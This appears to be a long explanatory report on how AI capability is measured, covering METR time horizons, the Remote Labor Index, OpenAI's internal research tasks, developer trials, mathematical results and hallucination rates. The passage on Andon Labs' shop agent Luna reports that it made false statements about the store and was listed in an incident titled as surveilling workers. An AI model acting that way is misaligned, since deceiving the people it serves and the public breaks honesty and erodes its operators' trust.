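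METR has acknowledged much of this uncertainty. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the original study's lead authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the horizons. In March, METR (2026) examined how errors in the human times affect the horizons. These errors blur the relationship between task length and success, which makes the curve too flat. For a model that can already do most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. Correcting for this might reduce the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

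Other errors make models look worse than they are. METR leaves out failed human attempts when it sets a task's length, so its times may be too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR also pays its testers bonuses for speed, which pushes the times toward a lower bound, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

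The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon, because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out when one model's horizon is divided by another's. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which was impossible to test with the public data. Those tasks would then seem shorter than they are, and growth would seem slower.

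Forecasts also assume that growth will stay exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four growth curves fit the data equally well but gave very different predictions. Models would reach a horizon of 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 if exponential growth stays steady, but could reach it as early as 2028 if growth accelerates. In response to such questions, METR says that an exponential fitted the models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. This is a good reason to reject linear growth, but it doesn't rule out a gradual acceleration since early 2025.

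### Unrealistic tasks

Another common objection is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness," such as whether the task is novel, resources are limited or the situation changes during the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the average rating as 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones.

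METR replies that models were improving at about the same rate on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which is some evidence that progress isn't confined to clean tasks. But no task was messy in more than half of the 16 ways, so the comparison can't show whether the same is true of the messiest jobs.

The human times also describe people who are new to the project. When METR compared outside contractors with the regular maintainers of its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. If that ratio held elsewhere, a job that takes a newcomer 12 hours would take an experienced colleague between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours. METR therefore says that a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job.

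Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty in some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success in video-understanding tasks, and that other researchers found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. METR considers a horizon meaningless when this relationship is too weak. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work, so Astra's work-week horizon applies mainly to software and related fields.

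Kwa and colleagues argued that the trend would matter even if their horizon estimates were ten times too long. A tenfold error is about 3.3 doublings, so at the current rate models would reach any given horizon only about a year later. This argument depends on models improving at real work as fast as they do on METR's tasks. Naam (2026) disputes this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work to argue that the gap between the two is growing.

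## Why do high test scores not carry over fully to real work?

GPT-6 Astra completes about 21% of the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects with a median length of 11.5 hours. Yet its time horizon of about a work week suggests that it could handle most jobs that take a professional a day or two. If a work week is 40 hours, METR's formula gives Astra roughly a 70% chance of completing an 11.5-hour task.

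### Paid freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the test in *Remote Labor Index* mostly from completed projects. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork, a hiring platform, and bought past projects from them for an average of $41 each. The final set has 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development, product design, audio production and data analysis. Each includes a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project originally cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours.

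An agent receives the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work. Three people then compare its version with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The agent's score is the percentage of projects on which its work is judged at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but an agent's design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

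In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Its successes would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. A common failure was a video far shorter than the client had asked for, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes. In some architectural projects, the house looked different from one 3D view to the next. The agents did better at making sound effects and logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

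Over 13 months, the best result rose from one project in 40 to about two in five. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 each scored about 21%.

A client still couldn't hand over two-fifths of all freelance work to Fable 5.2 without someone checking which results are acceptable. The index also leaves out tutoring, project management and anything else that requires talking with a client or working in a team. Mazeika and colleagues warn that even an agent that scored 100% might do worse than people at those jobs.

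However, failing at 59% of the projects doesn't mean Fable 5.2 is worse than a typical freelancer. On each project, it competes with a specialist in that kind of work, and nobody has measured how often a second specialist would match the first. Few people could do acceptable work in even a handful of the index's 23 categories.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has measured how well agents do the work that its own researchers give them. In *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, the company announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern." It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

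The agents needed a good deal of that direction. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still chose the research priorities. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

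OpenAI published a second report under the same main title on November 18. The upper half of this table shows the report's estimates of how often agents finished tasks without human help, as given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The lower half applies METR's formula to those rates, treating the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| OpenAI's own research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
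|---|---|---|
| Unaided success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The implied horizons are rough, especially the 80% horizon, which is far shorter than the shortest tasks in the table. But a 50% horizon of about two hours is still much shorter than a work week. Part of the difference arises because a task counts as a failure if a person stepped in, whether to correct an agent that had gone wrong or because the researcher had changed their mind.

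The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. As The Rundown AI notes, researchers may have become better at choosing tasks that agents can do, which would exaggerate the models' improvement. They may also have started giving agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement.

Coding agents' success varied greatly with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. An average over all research tasks is therefore a poor guide to success on any one of them.

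Google has published less detail. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work.

### Naam's comparison and its critics

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction novelist, compared these companies' figures with the horizons that forecasters use, concentrating on the 80% horizon. One method of extrapolation converts the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, into a METR-style horizon. It gives 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

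In an addendum to his article, Naam addresses three objections from critics. One is that the ECI may not be the best measure. The 26.7 hours is converted from this index, and an error in the conversion can change the result a great deal. METR's own finding for Astra, a 50% horizon of 40 hours, provides a check. Given the slopes METR has found for its curves, it implies an 80% horizon of four to eight hours. That is 20 to 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the choice of index explains much of the 133-fold gap, but a large gap remains.

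Anthropic may be far ahead of other companies, but that can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41 that Naam found by comparing OpenAI's and Google's internal horizons with the extrapolated horizons of matching models. Anthropic's lead could affect the comparison that uses the 26.7-hour figure, because that figure describes the best models from any company, and OpenAI's researchers weren't necessarily using anything as good. Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index, nearly twice Astra's, suggests that Anthropic has some advantage.

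Anthropic hasn't published figures that would settle the question. It estimates that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure can't be compared with OpenAI's rate of unaided success.

The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious. A researcher may ask an agent for an improvement that doesn't exist, or for a repair to a system that the agent has no permission to change. METR can remove such tasks from its test, and *METR Time Horizons* mentions that METR dropped several flawed tasks in January. A company that studies its researchers' real requests has to include the impossible ones.

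Impossible tasks distort the 80% horizon, which Naam chose, the most. If a fifth of all requests are impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed more than 80% of the time, however short the tasks are. If 15% are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Under METR's formula, its 80% horizon would then appear five to ten times shorter than it is.

The same flaw would shorten the 50% horizon by less than half, so a comparison at 50% is more reliable. At that level, the horizon is about 2.2 hours on OpenAI's tasks and 40 hours on METR's, a factor of 18. Assuming that 15% of the tasks are impossible would reduce the factor to between 10 and 12. Naam is right that the benchmarks suggest much longer horizons than the companies see in practice, but the gap is probably closer to tenfold than a hundredfold.

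Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The success rates in the table fit this claim, since the implied 80% horizon barely moved in seven months while the 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.6. This pattern would appear if a fixed share of requests were impossible, because better models would finish more of the long tasks but still fail at some short ones. It would also appear if agents often failed at easy work, and OpenAI's averages are consistent with both explanations.

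### A shop run by an agent

Freelance projects and research tasks begin with someone saying what to do. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI models for their makers, gave an agent called Luna a much more open-ended job. Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

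Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes empty front windows, no sign outside and no price tags. The stock included two copies of an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms and a great many candles. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), adds that Luna made false statements about the store and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. (An AI wrote the entry's summary, so it deserves some caution.)

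Avoiding these mistakes doesn't require expert knowledge. Any shop assistant would notice the missing price tags, and most would wonder about the candles. Luna could do many of the job's separate tasks, such as writing an advertisement or interviewing by phone, but was poor at noticing what the shop as a whole needed.

Luna forecast a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that was unlikely. They had not expected the shop to run smoothly. One founder, Axel Backlund, said in Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* that they were doing this early, "even with scheduling mistakes," to show what would soon be possible. The other, Lukas Petersson, told Fortune (2026) that Andon Labs had gone on to run cafés the same way. A lead agent acts as chief executive, other agents handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages, and people do the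 physical work.

Andon Labs makes its money by testing models on real-world tasks, so it benefits from publicity whether Luna succeeds or fails. One shop can't show how often such agents would fail. People who open shops often lose money too. The early reports describe models from spring 2026, before Astra or Fable 5.2. Still, the shop tests things that benchmarks mostly leave out, such as deciding what to do next when no one has set a task.

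### Programmers who worked more slowly

METR found a gap between tests and work in a 2025 randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, most an hour or two long, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They expected AI to save them time, but tasks took about 20% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

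This result describes the tools of early 2025, and METR has had trouble repeating the experiment with newer ones. It began a larger study that August, but METR (2026) reported in February that the data were unreliable, mainly because many programmers declined to take part rather than work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore probably missed the people and tasks that benefited most from AI, which would make AI look less useful than it was.

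Even so, the estimates had moved in AI's favor. Programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included a slowdown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks for which the programmers had predicted a large benefit, so they had some idea of where AI would help.

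METR has since tried a method that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and asked them to speed up a program for training models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

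That is a large gain from one model to another released the same year. But the pilot used one self-contained task with a clear numerical score, the program's running time. The 2025 trial used many tasks from projects that the programmers already knew, where a change also had to fit with years of earlier decisions. Newer models would surely do better in that setting than the old ones, though probably by less than 1.8 times if the main difficulty is understanding the project.

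### Tasks that are easy to check

Verifiable tasks suit both benchmarks and reinforcement learning because software can score them easily. Developers therefore train their models most heavily on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, so a high score reflects how well a model performs under the most favorable conditions.

Epoch AI found signs of this when it examined whether AI progress had accelerated. It found acceleration on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no access to outside tools, perhaps because developers had not trained their models for that kind of setup. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML V2, so it might have missed an acceleration. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent improvement came from combining models with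 tools such as code interpreters and verifiers. He expects this method to work best for coding and similar work.

Many projects on the Remote Labor Index have no automatic check, so an agent that designs a building or a game has to look at the result and notice what is wrong with it. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures in 2025 to agents' inability to verify and correct their own work, especially when checking required seeing, hearing or trying out the product. METR similarly found that models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks, partly because the models of the time perceived the screen poorly.

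Checking is only part of the explanation. Serving code can be run and tested, yet OpenAI's agents did badly at writing it. This may be because such code must work with a large existing system whose requirements nobody has fully written down.

### Unwritten context

A fair benchmark has to include all the information needed to complete its tasks. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained for this reason, but notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, familiarity with existing code and knowledge that people have never put into words. An employee may know that one customer always wants the shorter version, or that a strange line of code prevents a failure that happened two years ago. Someone could give a model this information, but people often don't realize that they have it.

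This helps explain why AI slowed down the programmers in METR's first trial. They already had the context, so explaining it to a model and correcting the model's guesses could take longer than doing the work themselves. A newcomer to the project would have lost less time by using AI.

Missing context explains much less of the agents' failure on the Remote Labor Index, where they failed at most projects. The briefs and files contain enough information for the job, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required questions to the client. Agents would probably do even worse on ordinary freelance jobs with a vague brief, where part of the work is finding out what the client wants.

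Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects people to keep much of this unwritten part of the work. In his view, once people understand something well enough to specify it as a task, they can hand it to AI. They are left with the work between the tasks, which is hard to formalize but still essential. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. These companies release products somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. If he is right, an agent could score 100% on a benchmark of separate tasks and still be unable to replace the people who connect those tasks.

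### Small errors over many steps

A long job can fail because of a single mistake. Suppose it has n steps, the agent succeeds at each with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, then:

chance of finishing the whole job = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% of 20-step jobs, since 0.95^20 is about 0.36. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82% of 20-step jobs, but only 37% of 100-step jobs. The two agents would look almost equally good on a test of single steps, scoring 95% and 99%.

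One weak step can matter more than a slightly lower average. *On Jaggedness* points out that an agent is limited if it is likely to fail at any task in a sequence. An agent with a 99% chance of succeeding at each of 19 steps and a 50% chance at the last finishes the whole sequence only 41% of the time. A model might research, write and format a report very well and still be useless for the job if it often sends the report to the wrong person. The essay also predicts that companies will redesign jobs around the steps AI does well, so the way jobs are structured today may not limit agents forever.

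The formula underestimates an agent's chance of success when the agent can repair its mistakes. An agent that errs on 5% of steps has a 36% chance of finishing 20 steps, but this rises to 60% if it notices and fixes half of its errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the published version of METR's original study, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

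Benchmarks with automatic tests make such repairs easier, because an agent can often see from a failed test that something is wrong. Luna had no such signal when it ordered the candles. At OpenAI, people supply some of the missing corrections, which may be why so many of the longer successful tasks involved at least one intervention.

### Preparation for the test

Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private so that developers can't train models on them, and they block websites where agents might find some of the professionals' results.

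Keeping a test's tasks secret doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones, as ARC Prize believes they did for its earlier benchmarks. METR's test is more exposed because many of its tasks come from a collection whose descriptions are public. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a company could generate exercises from these descriptions or pay an outside firm to write some. Companies also have commercial reasons to train on cybersecurity and machine learning, which the test covers, so a developer might unintentionally raise its METR score more than its models' general ability.

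A model that has practiced thousands of security puzzles may actually be better at finding security flaws. But its score on those puzzles is misleading when people treat it as evidence of how well the model does accounting or runs a shop, which it has practiced much less.

### The ability in the name

A benchmark often covers less than its name suggests. The Remote Labor Index includes no interaction with clients or colleagues, ARC-AGI-3 contains only small grid games, and METR's time horizons are based mostly on software tasks.

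The size of an improvement is similarly hard to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same amount of extra heat. A rise from 40% to 50% on a benchmark may take much more or much less ability than a rise from 80% to 90%, depending on which tasks its designers happened to include. Lewis says the scores give a distorted picture of true ability. If so, a tenfold gap between a test horizon and a real-work horizon is evidence that the two sets of tasks differ, and that nobody should use one to predict the other directly. It doesn't show that models have a tenth of the ability the test suggests.

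### When tests understate ability

Tests can also make models look worse than they are. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 scored 0.8% when it operated a computer through the screen and 1.7% when it typed commands. The change of harness doubled the score, though the difference was only two projects. On ARC-AGI-3, as with Astra's two results, the harness had a much larger effect in absolute terms. A low effort setting can also make a model look less capable than it is.

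Flawed questions lower scores as well. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible or have wrong answers in the scoring key, a perfect model gets 95%, and observers may mistake the missing 5% for a weakness. This affects the best models most, because faulty tasks make up a large share of their remaining failures.

A completion rate can also miss the value of partial help. The main score of the Remote Labor Index gives no credit for a design that a professional could finish in an hour, and OpenAI's rate of unaided success doesn't count a task that needed one brief correction. OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents useful despite their failures. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI per day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day. In a survey of 101 people described by The Rundown AI, the median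 respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the leading agents.

Heavy use doesn't prove that the agents work well, especially at a company that sells the product and doesn't pay list prices for it. The same researchers complained of "AI slop" and criticized the agents' judgment. But people with free access to human help still gave agents a large part of their work, which they would be unlikely to do if the test scores were meaningless.

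Scores on real work are also rising quickly. The implied 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks was about 2.2 hours in October 2026, close to METR's estimate for o3, a model from April 2025. This comparison puts performance on OpenAI's tasks about a year and a half behind performance on METR's test. The delay was about a year in March 2026, which supports Naam's view that the gap is widening. Still, the horizon on OpenAI's tasks has been doubling about every five months. If that continued, agents would reach a work-week horizon on those tasks around the middle of 2028, though an estimate from only two months of data could easily be wrong by a year or more.

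## Which abilities do critics say are still missing?

Some critics doubt in general terms that models have caught up with people. Toby Walsh told Information Age that he'd "be amazed if" GPT-6 Astra "really has matched all human cognitive capabilities." Marcus called Astra impressive on the day of its release but predicted "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks." Others say more specifically that models can't keep what they learn, need too much data, lack originality, can't detect gaps in their knowledge or can't act in the physical world.

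### Lasting learning

A language model stops learning when its developers finish training it. Its weights, the numbers set during training, then stay the same however much people use it. If an agent spends a day working out why a company's billing system fails every March, the same model will start its next run without that knowledge unless the agent or a person wrote it down. Ajeya Cotra named learning on the job as one of the main things agents did worse than people, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing new memories.

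Written notes can make up for part of this. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many agents work together on research mathematics. In one run, which used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agents worked on a geometry problem for 15 rounds, and the software passed partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. The model's weights never changed, but later rounds could build on earlier ones. Notes have an advantage over human memory, because a thousand agents can read what one of them has written. But they hold only what someone managed to put into words, and that leaves out much of the skill a cook gains by making the same sauce two hundred times.

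Another substitute is to give the model all the past material each time. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from a firm that tests AI models, reports that Google's Carbon accepts up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 750,000 English words, or less than eight weeks of material for an employee who reads and writes 20,000 words a day. The model must also reprocess the material at every step. Google's standard price for a million tokens is $4, or 20 cents if the system has recently processed the same text. At the lower price, an agent with a million-token record would spend about $200 on rereading it over 1,000 steps.

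Retraining does change a model's weights, but it is slow, and training on new material can damage older abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They can reduce it by mixing old examples with the new ones or by adjusting only a small part of the model, but someone then has to choose the examples and test the result. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that one update, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of questions about software because it was more likely to leave out key facts. Forgetting may not have caused the drop, but a company that let its model learn continuously would have to watch for such losses all the time.

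A company whose model kept learning from users would also have to decide what the model keeps from each user. Millions of people use the same weights, so what the model learned at one law firm could turn up in its answers to another. The company could give each customer a separate version, but its safety tests of the original might no longer apply to those versions. Even a good method of continual learning might therefore take time to reach ordinary users.

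### Learning from little data

Joscha Bach, a researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects to how much text and computing power models need. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be "much more compact than us" and would learn and reason better than people despite having read far less. A person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words by adulthood, while developers train leading models on trillions.

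One reply is that evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a baby is born ready to notice faces, follow moving objects and pick up a language. On this view, training has to give a model what people get from both evolution and childhood. Children also learn from what they see, touch and try, which a count of words leaves out.

The reply explains only part of the difference. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, and it has to describe the whole body. Evolution can't have stored anything like a library in that space, so it must have supplied mostly a good way of learning. Bach complains that AI developers haven't found one as good.

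But his standard is higher than AGI requires, because he asks for a system that learns from less data than people do. His objection is about how efficiently a system could learn, and an inefficient one might still do everything a person can. Data efficiency limits what a model can do only where data are scarce, as with a language that has few written records or a disease with forty known patients. Even there, a trained model may need only a few examples, as Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest.

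Bach also complained that models use vast computing power even for the simplest query. But the cost of a given level of performance is falling quickly. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on the firm's combined index in November, two months after Astra's release, for about 15% of the cost per task. Prices are only a rough guide to computing power, because companies can also lower them by accepting smaller profits.

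### Originality

Ben Goertzel has used Astra and told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do on his own, only faster. In his view it still lacks a creative spark. As a judgment of one product this may be fair, but AI systems solved several problems in 2026 that had defeated mathematicians for decades. (Unreleased models produced some of the solutions, so they show what AI can do better than what Astra can.)

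One of these was the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The goal is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a square with sides one unit long make four such pairs, but rearranging them into two equilateral triangles that share a side makes five.

For large numbers of points, Erdős used a square grid. In a grid of whole-number coordinates, every point away from the edge has 12 others exactly 5 units away, because 25 can be written as 5² + 0² and as 3² + 4². Shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, and those 12 points are one unit away. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in many more ways, so a bigger grid can give each point more such neighbors. For some constant c, the number of unit-distance pairs is then at least:

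n^(1 + c ÷ log log n)

The extra part of the exponent, c ÷ log log n, shrinks toward zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the extra part shrinks toward zero for every arrangement, so none could be much better than the grid. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Even if δ is small, the ratio of pairs in these arrangements to pairs in the grid grows without limit as n increases.

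The proof starts by writing points on a plane as complex numbers. In the shrunken grid, each step of length one is a number of size 1, such as 3/5 + 4i/5. The model used much larger number systems, called number fields, which contain many more numbers of size 1 without needing large denominators. Each such number gives another direction in which a point can have a neighbor one unit away.

Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the argument. Alon, Bloom and colleagues write in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation. They add that the proof depends on ideas that can be traced, "at least in retrospect," to earlier mathematicians. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest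 math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming." Several experts also thought a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new insights that help with other problems.

These are reasons not to call the proof revolutionary, but it can still be original. Much of the best human mathematics also applies a known tool where nobody had thought to use it. Daniel Litt, one of the nine, called the proof the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026).

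This is the geometry problem from the 15-round run described above. *Stellar Colosseum* reports that the agents, working without internet access, produced a 22-page draft with the same central approach as OpenAI's proof. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's model was just lucky. It may also mean that the solution was closer to known mathematics than 80 years of failure suggested, and that few people had looked in the right place. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, told Scientific American that AI systems can work "for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed. That kind of persistence can lead to the same discoveries as a creative spark, though it isn't quite the same thing.

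The Navier–Stokes result is harder to interpret because people disagree about where its central idea came from. The equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force, with density set to 1. Viscosity tends to even out the flow, while the second term on the left can concentrate it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up," reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer.

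OpenAI published a computer-checked proof in September that a flow can blow up under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced the model.

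Even if the idea was human, as Buckmaster says, the agents showed great skill in carrying it out. They may have found the idea too if OpenAI is right, and that would be much stronger evidence of originality. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with a lot of help from AI, that a flow can blow up even when f is zero. Terence Tao discusses the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). When people and AI work together that closely, it may be impossible to say which of them was original.

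The same month, Anthropic's Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, adds that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Outside mathematics, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

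These results make it hard to argue that AI can't find original solutions. But people had chosen the three famous mathematical problems long before, and had marked them as important by offering prizes. A mathematician deciding what to study has to judge without such guidance which question is within reach, and which would teach people something even if the answer turned out to be dull. Models seem to have done less well at this kind of judgment. In METR's trial, staff found none of the models' research designs useful.

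Solving problems and choosing them overlap, because anyone working on a hard proof has to keep deciding which smaller question to try next. Models evidently do this well enough to finish such proofs. The outcome of a proof eventually shows whether those choices were good, but it may take decades to learn whether a new field of study was worthwhile. The best evidence that a model can choose worthwhile problems would be specialists spending years on a question it came up with, and 2026 is too early to expect much of that.

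### Knowing what one does not know

Language models sometimes give false answers with complete confidence, which researchers call hallucination. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test that Artificial Analysis uses to measure this, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software. A model has to answer from memory, without searching the web, and is told to answer only if it is confident. For one question, the model has to give the energy content of a kind of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't sure, the question counts as not attempted.

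The test's "hallucination rate" is a share of the questions that the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

A rate of 59% therefore means that when the model didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of a partial answer or none, not that 59% of all its answers were false.

Leading models' rates differed widely in the autumn of 2026. In October, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. In November, it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Fable 5.2 had the most correct answers, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so readers can use it to work out the figures missing from the table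 below.

| Model | Correct answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | About 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | About 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65% (calculated) | 50% | About 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | About 57% (calculated) | About 12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Second to Fable 5.2 | 59% | At most about 21 |

Fable 5.2 has a hallucination rate about 14 times as high as Argon's but gives only about six times as many wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. Which model is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a wrong answer does p times as much harm as a right answer does good. Over 100 questions, Argon's 48 right and 2 wrong answers are then worth 48 − 2p, and Fable 5.2's 79 right and 12 wrong answers are worth 79 − 12p. Fable 5.2 is better only if p is below 3.1. It would be the better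 choice for a pub quiz. Argon would be better for looking up drug doses, where p can be far higher than 3.1.

More knowledge doesn't by itself make a model better at declining questions it can't answer. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' combined index, but its hallucination rate was also higher, at 59% compared with 50%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Effort settings also matter. Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high.

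This suggests that developers could largely fix the problem if they prioritized it. Jackson and colleagues cite research that attributes the problem to how developers test models. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know," so a model scores better by guessing, like a student in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. OpenAI has made progress before. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. The rise in November shows that such progress doesn't necessarily last.

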